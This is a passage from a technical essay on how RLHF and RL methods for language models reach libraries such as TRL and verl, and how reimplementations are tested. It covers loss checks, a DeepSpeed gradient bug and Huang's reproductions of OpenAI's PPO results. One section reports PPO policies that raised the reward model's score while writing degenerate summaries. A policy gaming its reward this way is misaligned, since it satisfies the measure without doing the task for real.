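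To get the denominator, Pan screened 139,135 computer science preprints and kept the 6,939 that mention both language models and reinforcement learning in the title or abstract. A method counted as general if it was the paper's main contribution and the paper presented it for language models broadly, not for one task. A manual review of 200 papers confirmed the labels for 188 of them. DPO variants that train on fixed datasets went into a separate category, so the 2.3% excludes the many preference losses in TRL's DPO trainer.

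### A growing supply and a steady intake

Older papers have had more time to reach a library, so Pan used the same 180-day window for every paper. The number of general methods grew from 72 in the first quarterly cohort to 386 in the fifth, but the number included within 180 days stayed between five and seven, so the share included fell from 6.9% to 1.3%.

Counting methods by the date their code arrived gives a more favorable result. Three general methods entered their first library in the first quarter of 2025, ten in the fourth quarter, and nine in the first quarter of 2026. Part of this rise was inevitable because the count covers only papers published from January 2025 on, so there were few methods to add at the start. On either count, the libraries added methods far more slowly than researchers proposed them.

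Methods that reach a library usually do so quickly. For the 49 methods with an exact date, the median time from first publication to a main branch was 30 days. GSPO reached TRL in three days, and verl, OpenRLHF, ROLL and slime within a week. In the month GSPO appeared, 43 other papers proposed general methods, and the methods from two of them have reached at least one of the seven libraries. The 30-day median covers only methods that were added, so it can't be used to estimate the wait for a typical paper's method.

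### What the included papers have in common

Pan compared 31 papers from 2025 that a library had included with 150 that no library had included, chosen at random from the same quarters. The people who recorded the papers' features did not know which group each paper belonged to. Percentages leave out papers that did not report the feature.

| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
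| Trained a policy with at least 30 billion parameters | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in an existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Added a training stage, model or system component | 26% | 53% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Named a training failure as its motivation | 84% | 70% |
| Linked its training code | 44% | 44% |

The included papers used large models more often than the rest did, but they did not stand out for publishing code. The gap in model size remained after Pan removed every paper from a company that maintains one of the libraries (6 of 19 against 9 of 119). This does not show that a bigger experiment would get a method included, because a team that can train a 30-billion-parameter model often has other advantages, such as engineers, a known name and experience of failures that occur only in large runs. Pan also singled out the gaps in model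 size and in small loss changes because they had the largest ratios among the features with enough papers to compare, and gaps chosen this way tend to look larger than they are.

Pull requests for small changes to a loss had a median of 88 changed lines, compared with 80 for new loss terms, so shorter code doesn't seem to explain why small changes are popular. A likelier reason, which Pan did not test, is that one extra setting in an existing trainer is easier to explain and maintain than a new stage of training.

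Adoption also varied with the part of the algorithm a method changed. Ten of the 187 methods that changed clipping, loss averaging or the correction for outdated rollouts reached a library, compared with four of the 554 that changed how rollouts are sampled or how credit is divided among tokens. This comparison may understate the use of the second group, because people can often program sampling and rewards themselves.

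### Who writes the library version

For 18 of the 37 papers, a named person who was not an author committed at least one of the implementations. For another 12, only the papers' own authors committed implementations. For the remaining seven, Pan could not match the accounts to people or had no author list to compare.

Outsiders added the most widespread methods more often than the papers' authors did. Thirteen recent methods, four of them from the DAPO paper, are now in three or more libraries. Of the 70 separate additions that put them there, people outside the author list made 40, paper authors made six, and accounts that Pan could not identify made 18. The other six were for a method that first appeared in a blog post without an author list. Authors had a larger role in adding the 38 methods found in just one library, 13 of which first arrived through an author's commit, mostly as example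 recipes.

The version of a popular method available to most people was therefore usually implemented by someone other than its creators. Pan compared only names, so the data do not show whether an outside contributor ported the creators' released code, consulted them, or worked from the formulas alone.

### Rules and habits of four libraries

In the table, "prior mergers" are people who had already merged a pull request in that library. Pan uses them as a stand-in for maintainers. The last column covers proposals for methods that none of the seven libraries included. Lapsed proposals are those closed for inactivity.

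| Library | Recent methods added | Median days after publication | Pull requests adding methods: opened by prior mergers | Proposals for other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 30 | 25 | 1 of 27 | 20: 12 open, 7 lapsed, none declined |
| TRL | 24 | 35 | 13 of 23 | 18: 3 open, 2 lapsed, 10 declined or redirected |
| NeMo-RL | 14 | 167 | 2 of 13 | 2: both open |
| AReaL | 14 | 170 | 3 of 13 | 1: lapsed |
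| ROLL | 12 | 99 | no pull requests | none |
| slime | 11 | 64 | 6 of 7 | 4: 2 open, 2 redirected |
| OpenRLHF | 9 | 34 | 4 of 5 | 3: all open |

TRL's maintainers write many of the additions themselves and turn down more proposals than the maintainers of any other library. They mostly cite low demand and the work of maintaining another option, which fits Hugging Face's policy of promoting experimental code once the community shows interest. However, requests are a weak measure of demand. The most requested method across all seven libraries, DAPO's dynamic sampling, drew eight requests in 21 months, but every library except TRL now has it.

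In their contributing guide, verl's maintainers welcome contributions of any kind and ask for automated tests "if possible". They set no minimum for evidence or demand. Contributors add many methods as recipes, which are complete examples kept in a separate repository since January 2026. According to the instructions, a recipe should include a reproducible training script, performance figures and a citation. Each recipe also has a file specifying the verl version it needs, and the DAPO recipe has an option that installs the version tied to the paper. Pinning the version helps people rerun the original experiment, but a recipe pinned to an old version will lack later bug fixes.

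slime is much more restrictive. Z.ai, the company that develops the GLM models, uses it for its own reinforcement learning, and the project's policy, *Contributing to slime*, puts the company's internal requirements first. The maintainers accept bug fixes and general performance improvements. They exclude features that neither automated tests nor Z.ai's routine training can verify, and they send full reproductions of algorithms to separate repositories. Code that a company runs every week is more likely to have its errors found, but a method that Z.ai does not need has little chance of entering slime.

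At NeMo-RL, reviewers asked for training results in 8 of the 13 merged pull requests that added methods. Developers can use such evidence and later bypass it. In June 2025, a developer implemented a correction to the gradient of the KL penalty as an optional switch, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a bug fix made the corrected gradient standard in every run with a KL penalty.

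### Evidence, silence and removal

Across the libraries, Pan examined 88 merged pull requests that had added recent methods. Training results appeared in 26 of them. They were about as common among the proposals that nobody merged, at 9 of 28 pull requests, so showing results did not separate successful from unsuccessful ones. In the other 62 merged cases, the public discussion contains no run showing that the new code trains a model as intended. The contributor may have done one privately. (How much such a run proves is a separate matter, taken up in the next section.)

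Reviewers concentrated on the code. Reviewers or other participants raised concerns about design in 50 of the 88 merged pull requests, about tests or documentation in 39, and about evidence in 18. Maintainers merged 41 of the pull requests with at least one concern still open.

Rejection explains very little of why only 37 of the 1,598 papers had their methods included in a library. Pan searched 26,960 public issues, pull requests and discussions for the 1,561 methods that no library had included. Maintainers had declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of them. For 1,500, or 96%, no thread linked the paper or gave its identifier or title, and also searching by method name lowered that share only to 95%. The search could have missed proposals made in private chats.

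People who did propose a method often got no reply. Of the 28 unmerged pull requests, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days, and in 13 of those 17, nobody who had previously merged a pull request had replied. Half of the 28 had no reply from anyone except the proposer, compared with 17 of the 88 that maintainers merged.

Libraries tend to keep the methods they add. They have removed 4 of 114 additions. TRL dropped three experimental trainers, including the one for PAPO, and AReaL dropped a recipe. All of these methods date from 2025 or later, so the removal rate covers a short period and could still rise.

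### Overlap with the training of large models

A method's inclusion in a library does not show that anyone uses it. To find some evidence of use, Pan read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with at least 100 billion parameters. In six reports, the developers say they used at least one of the 13 widespread methods. Eight of the methods appear across these six reports, and the most common, token-level loss averaging, appears in three. Three reports, including one of those six, describe variants of the methods under different names.

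Two widely available methods first appeared in reports on large models, those for MiniMax-M1 and Ring-1T. Four of the 13 models were in turn trained with one of the seven libraries: GLM-4.5 with slime, Nemotron 3 Ultra with NeMo-RL, and both Ring-1T and the Ling and Ring 2.6 models with AReaL. MiniMax's developers tried Clip-Higher, which all seven libraries offer, but did not keep it. No report mentions using REINFORCE++, although five libraries include it. Wide availability is thus at best a rough indication that a method helps in large runs. The reports also contain only what the companies chose to disclose.

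### Consequences for published comparisons

No source in this area measures how researchers choose their baselines, so we can only infer how a library's selection of methods affects research. Researchers can use a method in the library by changing one setting, but they have to port any other method or run it in separate code with its own data handling and generation software. A team with limited time will probably compare its new idea with the methods the library offers. Many papers would then use the library's version of GRPO or DAPO in place of the published method, including any deviation its contributor introduced.

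Absence from a library is weak evidence against a method, because hardly any methods were proposed for inclusion and rejected. But it probably means that few independent teams will ever test the 1,561 methods outside the libraries, so their reported gains would rest mainly on the original experiments. Someone could check this with Pan's dataset by taking the included and unincluded papers from the same quarter and counting how often later papers rerun each one.

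## How a reimplementation is tested against the original

A library's version of a method can train a model successfully without doing what the original code did. How closely anyone can check for differences depends on what the original team released.

### What the original team makes available

With only a paper, a developer can compare formulas and final scores. If the code is released, the developer can also feed the same inputs to both implementations and compare the outputs. Using the released data rules out a data mismatch as the cause of a difference. With checkpoints (saved model weights), the developer can test the evaluation separately from the training, and with training logs, the developer can find the step at which two runs began to diverge.

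In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced weak supervised baselines in several papers to two bugs in shared training code. The more damaging bug affects users of the fine-tuning tool Llama-Factory only if they train with DeepSpeed and keep the optimizer in CPU memory. ReLIFT, a method that alternates supervised and reinforcement learning, was compared with a supervised baseline trained in Llama-Factory. The baseline's configuration file was not released, so outsiders cannot tell whether this bug lowered its score.

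A few teams release nearly everything. For Tülu 3 (2024), the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code, evaluation tools and the weights after each main stage. Its OLMo 3 release (2025) also covers pretraining. For Open-R1, Hugging Face had to build replacement datasets because DeepSeek had published R1's weights but not its training data or code. Limozin and colleagues used a subset of one of these datasets, about 46,000 problems, as the training set for their experiments.

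*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained an open 106-billion-parameter base model in eight stages. The supervised stage used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, with no newly generated answers. The paper reports scores after each stage. For example, reinforcement learning on instruction following raised the score on the IFBench test from 63.8 to 77.8. Reasoning training raised the score on GPQA, a set of science questions, from 68.2 to 73.5 but lowered the AIME 2025 score from 90.8 to 88.0. Someone repeating the recipe could use these scores to find the stage where their results begin to differ. Few groups can afford to try, because the supervised stage alone ran on 512 GPUs.

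The table lists the main tests, roughly from weakest to strongest. The later ones cover more of the training process but give less information about where an error is.

| Test | What it requires from the original team | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a hand-computed case | Formula | Wrong sign, swapped terms, wrong averaging | Wrong inputs to the loss |
| Log-probabilities and gradients on a fixed batch | Code and starting weights | Wrong masking, padding or gradient accumulation | Wrong sampling or learning-rate schedule |
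| Learning curves over several seeds | Training logs, or code and data to produce them | Errors that build up over many steps | Errors in the final evaluation |
| Released checkpoint in the new evaluation | Trained weights and published scores | Different prompts, answer parsing or length limits | Every training error |
| Final scores after training | Published scores, data and settings | Large errors anywhere | Small errors and errors that cancel |
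| Trend across model sizes | Results at several sizes | Errors that appear only at some sizes | A similar handicap at every size |

### Checking the loss

Developers often begin with a test weaker than any in the table. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation gives a command that trains with a dummy reward model to confirm that the trainer runs. In one of TRL's DPO tests, Hugging Face trained a tiny model and checked that a loss value existed and that the weights had changed. This test would still pass if a developer reversed the sign of the loss, which would make training favor the rejected completions.

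A hand-computed case would expose that error. The DPO pair from the first section, with log-ratios of 2 and −1 and $\beta = 0.1$, should give a loss of 0.554. Code that swapped the policy and the reference model would give 0.854. A test that used only the untrained model would miss the swap, because both versions would give 0.693.

A unit test's expected value can be wrong if the developer misreads the paper. In a pull request to TRL on GitHub, a developer argued that the library computed DAPO's loss incorrectly, because the paper averages over all completion tokens for each prompt. But the proposed code averages within each completion, as the original GRPO does. Suppose a prompt has two completions, one with 2 tokens that each have a loss of 1 and one with 8 tokens that each have a loss of 0. DAPO's formula gives $2/10 = 0.2$, whereas the proposed code gives $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. A unit test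 that expected 0.5 would pass even though the proposed code lacks DAPO's token-level averaging.

Errors in a library's loss function have reached users. According to the release notes for TRL 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, the maintainers corrected problems with the IPO loss, and new experiments then gave consistent results. An IPO baseline trained with an earlier version is therefore questionable, even if the researchers followed TRL's documentation exactly.

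Sometimes the formula is correct but a setting never reaches it. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their subnetworks, and an auxiliary loss helps spread the tokens among them. According to a TRL changelog reproduced by Safety CLI, the coefficient of this loss was always 0 during training in the DPO trainer. A unit test of the DPO formula would not have revealed the bug. Because of the duplicated code described earlier, the BCO, CPO, KTO and ORPO trainers had the same bug, and a contributor fixed those four in a separate pull request.

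### Comparing log-probabilities and gradients

In a stricter test, the developer loads the same weights into the original and new code, turns off random elements such as dropout, and gives both the same batch. The developer then compares the log-probability of every token, the loss, and the gradients, in that order. A difference in log-probabilities suggests a problem with the text formatting, the masking or the model code. If the log-probabilities agree but the gradients do not, the error is in a later step, such as the loss calculation. Rounding usually prevents exact equality, so the developer has to choose a tolerance.

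The test batch must resemble a real training batch. When a batch is too large for GPU memory, the trainer splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. In the DeepSpeed bug that Limozin and colleagues found, the gradients accumulated correctly on the GPU, but the code copied only the first micro-batch's gradients to the optimizer in CPU memory. If four micro-batches have gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8 for one weight, and the trainer divides each by four before adding them, the optimizer should receive 5. With the bug, it would receive 0.5, and three quarters of the examples would have no effect on the weights. A test with a single micro-batch would miss the bug because the copied gradient would be correct.

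The other bug was in OpenRLHF, which gave every micro-batch's mean loss equal weight even when some micro-batches contained more answer tokens than others. The result is still correct when these numbers are equal, so a test batch needs several micro-batches with different numbers of answer tokens to expose both bugs.

Developers can also run a comparison like this throughout training. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* compares the log-probabilities from generation with those from the training code for the same tokens. It averages $e^{|d|}$ over the tokens, where $d$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a difference of 0.1 on every token gives 1.105. Because this checks two parts of one system against each other, it would miss an error that affects both equally.

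### Comparing learning curves

Some errors become visible only over many training updates. Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four versions of OpenRLHF and an independent implementation in verl, using three seeds for each, and averaged the scores over six benchmarks.

| Code | Training loss compared with verl | Gradient norm compared with verl | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | Shifted and more variable | Much lower | 48.3 |
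| OpenRLHF with the averaging fixed | Shifted | Much lower | 49.1 |
| OpenRLHF with the optimizer fixed | Same level, but more variable | Matches | 53.4 |
| OpenRLHF with both fixed | Matches | Matches | 54.0 |
| verl | – | – | 53.8 |

Each bug changed the curves differently, which helped to identify the cause. Final scores alone would have shown only that OpenRLHF was about five points worse. The independent implementation was also essential because OpenRLHF, TRL and Llama-Factory all use DeepSpeed. Any two of them could have produced matching curves while sharing the DeepSpeed bug introduced in September 2024.

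Such comparisons are much easier when the original curves are public. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) collects about 25,000 reinforcement learning runs from 12 libraries, with a total duration of more than eight years. The tasks are mostly video games and simulated robots, not language models. Each run includes its full configuration, the exact versions of its dependencies, and the command that started it, including the random seed. For one of the libraries, CleanRL, a utility prints the commands needed to repeat a run. The records also include losses, KL estimates and system measurements, so a researcher can see when two implementations reach the same reward in different ways.

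In one case study, the team changed how PPO's value model computes its learning targets. They used the existing runs as the baseline and trained only the modified version, three times in each of 15 environments. The change hurt performance on Atari games but made little difference on the other tasks. In another case study, Cleanba's developers wanted to compare their distributed training library with earlier implementations of the algorithm IMPALA. Nobody had published the raw results, so they reran the earlier implementations and added the data to the collection. On 57 Atari games, the learning curves of one earlier implementation, moolib, varied markedly between hardware setups even with identical hyperparameters, while Cleanba's stayed consistent.

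Since a rerun with pinned software repeats any bug, a record of this kind is most useful as a target for an independent implementation.

Some language model libraries have adopted parts of this practice. Weights & Biases, which hosts Open RL Benchmark, also hosts reports from early 2023 that accompanied pull requests to trlX. When the developers removed an abstraction from the library's interface, they reran a PPO sentiment task and a summarization task from the main branch. Matching runs would show that the removal had not changed the library's behavior, but not that the earlier behavior matched any paper.

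### TRL's reproduction of "LoRA Without Regret"

The most detailed check in TRL's documentation concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common type of adapter. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, rank 1 means training 4,096 numbers instead of 4.2 million. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues reported that LoRA, if configured well, can match full fine-tuning with about two thirds of the computation. They found that even very low ranks were enough for reinforcement learning.

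Hugging Face tested this claim with TRL's GRPO trainer in its *LoRA Without Regret* guide, training SmolLM3-3B for 500 steps on mathematics problems with completions of up to 4,096 tokens. The LoRA run used rank 1, $\alpha = 32$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and the full fine-tuning run used $10^{-6}$. The average training reward followed the same curve in both runs, and LoRA used much less memory.

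This result supports the claim about LoRA on a model and dataset that the original reinforcement learning experiments did not use (those trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on other mathematics data). It is a much weaker test of TRL, because Hugging Face compared two TRL runs with each other and an error in the GRPO loss would have affected both. The guide gives no benchmark scores and no results from repeated seeds. The experiment used one learning rate per method, so it also cannot show that either rate was the best available. Repeating it requires the reported settings, because the guide's code example trains a different model, Qwen3-0.6B, at five times the LoRA learning rate.

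mlsquare, a separate group, filled one of these gaps in *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*. The best learning rate for LoRA on Qwen3-4B was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, the same ratio Hugging Face had used. LoRA again matched full fine-tuning when training data was limited. In supervised fine-tuning, lower ranks needed lower learning rates.

### Evaluating checkpoints and comparing final scores

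Before comparing final scores, a team can run the original authors' checkpoint through its own evaluation. If the result differs from the published score, the difference must come from something other than the new training code, possibly the prompts, the answer parser or the maximum completion length. Chang and colleagues evaluated three outside models in their own pipeline alongside Rufus-Air and marked the scores of six others as coming from public sources. Comparisons among the four models tested in the same way are therefore more reliable than those involving the other six.

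Evaluating LUFFY's original checkpoint would help explain why a reimplementation scored lower in mathematics. LUFFY adds expert solutions to the completions that GRPO learns from. Its developers reported an average of 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, but Limozin and colleagues obtained 46.3 with a reimplementation in a recent version of verl. On three tests outside mathematics, the averages were nearly equal, at 57.8 and 58.0. If the original checkpoint scored about 50 on mathematics in the new evaluation, the difference would have come from training. A score of about 46 would suggest that it came from the evaluation.

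The strongest test is whether the reimplementation reproduces a trend across several model sizes. According to the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face validated TRL's trainer for online DPO, which collects new preference pairs during training, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. These runs started from the supervised and reward models of an earlier reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work (the subject of the next section). Reusing those models removed two stages where the results could have diverged.

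Testing several model sizes can reveal bugs that a small model would never trigger. For example, a team might move the optimizer to CPU memory only for its largest model, to save GPU memory. In that case, the DeepSpeed bug would make the largest model fall short of the original results while the smaller ones matched them. Someone who did not suspect the code might conclude that the method stops working at scale.

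### Why agreement can mislead

Very different problems can produce the same score, so matching scores don't show that one setup is a faithful copy of another. The unpatched OpenRLHF baseline averaged 48.3. Limozin and colleagues also trained a supervised baseline with the settings of another paper, SRFT, which used one tenth the learning rate, twice the batch size and a different schedule, and it averaged 48.3 too. The individual scores were also close, at 25.8 and 26.0 on AIME 2024 and 85.9 and 85.5 on MATH-500.

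Tuning can hide a bug completely. Suppose a DPO trainer mistakenly halves $\beta$, so that a setting of 0.1 acts like 0.05. A researcher who tries several values will find that 0.2 reproduces the original results at 0.1, and every learning curve will match. The bug does harm when someone later copies 0.2 into a correct trainer. Errors can also offset one another, as when a lenient answer parser adds back the three points that a training bug removed. Comparing log-probabilities and gradients at the original settings protects well against such coincidences because it leaves nothing to tune.

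A mismatch can be equally hard to interpret. Weights & Biases' *TRL/Original DPO* report found that the original DPO code performed clearly better than TRL. But the original was run with full fine-tuning and 32-bit precision, while TRL was run with LoRA and 16-bit precision. The gap could therefore come from the code, the fine-tuning method or the precision.

The lower LUFFY score also has several possible explanations. Limozin and colleagues used the original hyperparameters, but they ran a newer version of verl, corrected the loss averaging and trained with only one seed. Their supervised baseline varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points on the same average, but LUFFY might vary more. The lower score is a reason to doubt that 50.1 is easy to obtain with current code, but it does not show that LUFFY's developers reported their result incorrectly.

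### Coding agents as reimplementers

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, can now do some of this work. The Hugging Face Paper Index includes a command for reading papers in a terminal and recommends it for agents. But an agent that copied settings from the index would also copy the mismatched update schedules in the GRPO and DAPO entries.

OpenAI introduced PaperBench in 2025 to measure how well agents can reproduce research. An agent receives one of 20 machine learning papers and must write the code without using the authors' own, then run the experiments. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to develop grading criteria, which it divided into 8,316 items. Some items test whether the code contains a required component, and others test whether it runs or produces the right result. In the first tests, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21%. That model dates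 from 2024, so the score doesn't show what current agents can do.

Grading an agent on whether its code has the right components also gives weaker evidence than a numerical comparison. An agent could implement every formula correctly but still lose most of each batch by calling an affected version of DeepSpeed. An agent that writes its own unit tests may also put the same misreading of the paper into both the code and the expected values. Where the original code is public, running both implementations on the same batch would catch such a misreading without relying on the agent's understanding of the paper.

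## Two detailed reproductions of OpenAI's RLHF results

Shengyi Huang and several groups of coauthors applied many of these checks to two of OpenAI's early RLHF experiments, from 2019 and 2020. They published their code, training logs, and lists of details that OpenAI's papers mention briefly or not at all. Researchers who used PPO for robots and video games had already learned how much such details can matter.

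### What earlier work on PPO had found

OpenAI's researchers designed PPO as a simpler alternative to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between successive policies instead of clipping the ratio of their action probabilities. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine techniques in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper barely described, if at all. For example, the code rescaled rewards, lowered the learning rate during training and clipped the value model's predictions. Most of these techniques also work with TRPO, so they could compare both algorithms with and without them. The table gives the average reward on three simulated robots, with each average taken over at least 80 trained agents.

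| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra techniques | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra techniques | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Walker2d, the standard version of PPO beats the standard version of TRPO by 501 points. Without the extra techniques, PPO is 56 points behind, well within the margin of error. The test slightly favored TRPO, because the team searched for the best combination of techniques for it but gave PPO OpenAI's standard set. After a similar search, PPO without clipping scored 831 on Humanoid, about the same as standard PPO, but only 2,867 on Walker2d.

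In the ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), Huang and four coauthors listed 37 details of OpenAI's PPO code. Thirteen apply to any task, and the others apply to particular kinds of task or network. The team did not test which ones matter. They wanted to match OpenAI's results, but the code had changed over the years, so they first had to decide which results to match. On the Atari game Breakout, the PPO paper reported a score of 275, OpenAI's 2018 benchmark gave 114, and the final version of the code scored 409 when Huang's team ran it. They chose the final version and copied it closely, including its treatment of episodes that hit a time limit, which they thought was wrong.

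### Matching OpenAI's 2019 code

Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra took the same approach to language models in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). They wrote a PyTorch version of lm-human-preferences, the code OpenAI released with the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. They tested it on two tasks in which the model reads 64 tokens from a book and writes the next 24, with positive sentiment in one task and in descriptive language in the other. On both tasks, the new code's learning curves were nearly identical to those from OpenAI's code.

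OpenAI's code was difficult to run. It needed an old version of TensorFlow that does not work on A100 GPUs, and it ran out of memory on a single V100 and on eight 16 GB V100s. It ran only on eight 32 GB V100s, which the team could rent only from Amazon. Part of OpenAI's dataset had also been lost or corrupted, so the team substituted similar public data. The matching curves therefore do not confirm the numbers OpenAI published in 2019, but they are good evidence that the two programs do the same thing.

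The team did not reproduce OpenAI's 2019 summarization results. One run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000, at $31.21 an hour. The reward went up, but the model overfitted and did not learn the selective copying that Ziegler and colleagues had described. The hourly price is for the Amazon machine that OpenAI's code required, so the run apparently used the original code. If it did, the reimplementation did not cause the failure.

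Several of the details they listed involve small mismatches between the generation code and the training code. One is the sampling temperature. Before sampling, a model divides its raw token scores (logits) by the temperature, and OpenAI's code does the same when it computes log-probabilities for training. If two possible tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.81 at a temperature of 0.7, but training code that skipped the division would give it 0.73. When Hugging Face informally tested training without the division, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

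OpenAI's 2019 code also keeps sampling until it has 24 tokens, even if the model produces an end-of-text token earlier. Hugging Face's generation software normally stops at that token, so the team had to turn this off. They also had to choose a variance formula for normalizing rewards, because TensorFlow divides by the number of values and PyTorch divides by one less. The same ambiguity exists in GRPO's standard deviation.

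### Two versions of Adam

The most surprising difference was in Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v_t$, of its square. Both start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them at update $t$:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how quickly the averages forget old gradients and have nothing to do with the KL coefficient $\beta$. With learning rate $\alpha$, PyTorch then updates the weight $\theta$ by

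$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. TensorFlow adds $\varepsilon$ to the uncorrected $\sqrt{v_t}$ instead. Rearranged to look like the PyTorch formula, its update is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon / \sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a common value, $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ is 0.0316 at the first update. If $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, the constant in TensorFlow's denominator is then effectively $3.16 \times 10^{-4}$, about 32 times PyTorch's. Suppose a weight's first gradient is $10^{-4}$, so that $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ are both $10^{-4}$. PyTorch changes the weight by $0.91\alpha$ and TensorFlow by $0.24\alpha$. For a gradient of 0.01, the changes are almost equal, at $0.999\alpha$ and $0.97\alpha$.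 The difference also shrinks over time, and by update 1,000 TensorFlow's constant is about 1.26 times PyTorch's.

The paper that introduced Adam contains both formulas, so reporting "Adam with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$" does not fully specify the update. To measure the effect, the team saved prompts, completions and rewards from OpenAI's code, trained on them with each optimizer, and compared the policies after two epochs.

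| Measure | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch code, PyTorch Adam | PyTorch code, TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Changing the optimizer formula removed nearly all of the discrepancy. With the smallest GPT-2 model, both optimizers ended with roughly similar performance, so comparing only final results would not have revealed the problem. With GPT-2 XL, the largest version, PyTorch's Adam caused much larger spikes in KL divergence. In one sentiment run the divergence reached 17.5, although the code adjusts the KL penalty to aim for 6.

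### Reproducing the 2020 summarization results

OpenAI's next RLHF paper, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), reported that larger models gained more from human feedback. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) tested this trend with open models. OpenAI had released the data, which consist of 116,722 Reddit posts, each with a summary by its author, and 92,858 training pairs in which a labeler chose the better of two summaries.

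Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. They used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO at every model size, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate for each stage separately. Using one rate made the work easier to repeat and ruled out better tuning of the larger models as the cause of the trend. But that rate may have suited some sizes better than others.

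The reward models improved with size. The news articles in the table are a harder test because the reward models were trained only on Reddit posts. The last column shows how often the reward model and GPT-3.5 preferred the same summary.

| Model size | Accuracy on Reddit pairs | Accuracy on news pairs | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
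| 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |

These averages hide large differences between batches of labels. The 1B reward model was right 50.8% of the time on one batch, which is close to chance, and 77.1% on another, where it beat both larger models, which scored 70.8% and 74.5%. A researcher who tested only on that batch would have concluded the smallest model was best.

GPT-3.5 compared the PPO-trained models' summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose with model size, and the best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of the time. Two of the 1B runs won less than 20% of comparisons, and their KL divergences from the supervised model reached about 50 and 85. In one example, the policy had run words together without spaces. These runs still succeeded by PPO's objective, because the reward model's scores rose by more than the KL penalty. With the team's KL coefficient of 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts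 $0.05 \times 85 = 4.25$ points.

Huang and colleagues also reported that their 2.8B and 6.9B models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model. This shows that their code could train strong summarizers by the standards of 2020, but not that their version of PPO was better than OpenAI's, because their models were larger and had different pretraining.

Length also complicates the win rates, because PPO made summaries longer and GPT-3.5 picked longer ones more often. The team therefore compared summaries of similar length relative to the human-written one, and PPO still beat supervised fine-tuning at every length.

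### The details that could change the result

Huang and colleagues listed 25 details but tested only one of them, reward whitening, by training with and without it. Whitening divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation while keeping their mean. The model trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries that won less often, but at equal length the two models did about equally well. The paper gives reasons or small measurements for the other details, so the successful reproduction shows only that the combination works.

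End-of-text handling affects almost every stage. The reward model outputs a score at every token, but its training uses only the score at the end-of-text token, so the others mean little. In one example, a summary ended "leave me alone?" and the reward model gave −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. Code that read the score two tokens early would get a negative reward instead of a positive one.

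A completion with no end-of-text token has no valid score. The team gave such completions a fixed reward of −1, which also pushes the policy to finish within the 53-token limit. They took this rule from OpenAI's 2019 code and only suspected that the 2020 experiments had used it too.

Padding can undo this work. Training code pads the texts in a batch to equal length and leaves the padding tokens out of the loss. Many people use the end-of-text token as padding instead of adding a new one. The code then leaves out the real end-of-text tokens too, so the model doesn't learn to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models reliably ended their summaries. Padding on the left instead of the right made little difference, changing the 6.9B reward model's average score by only 0.0005.

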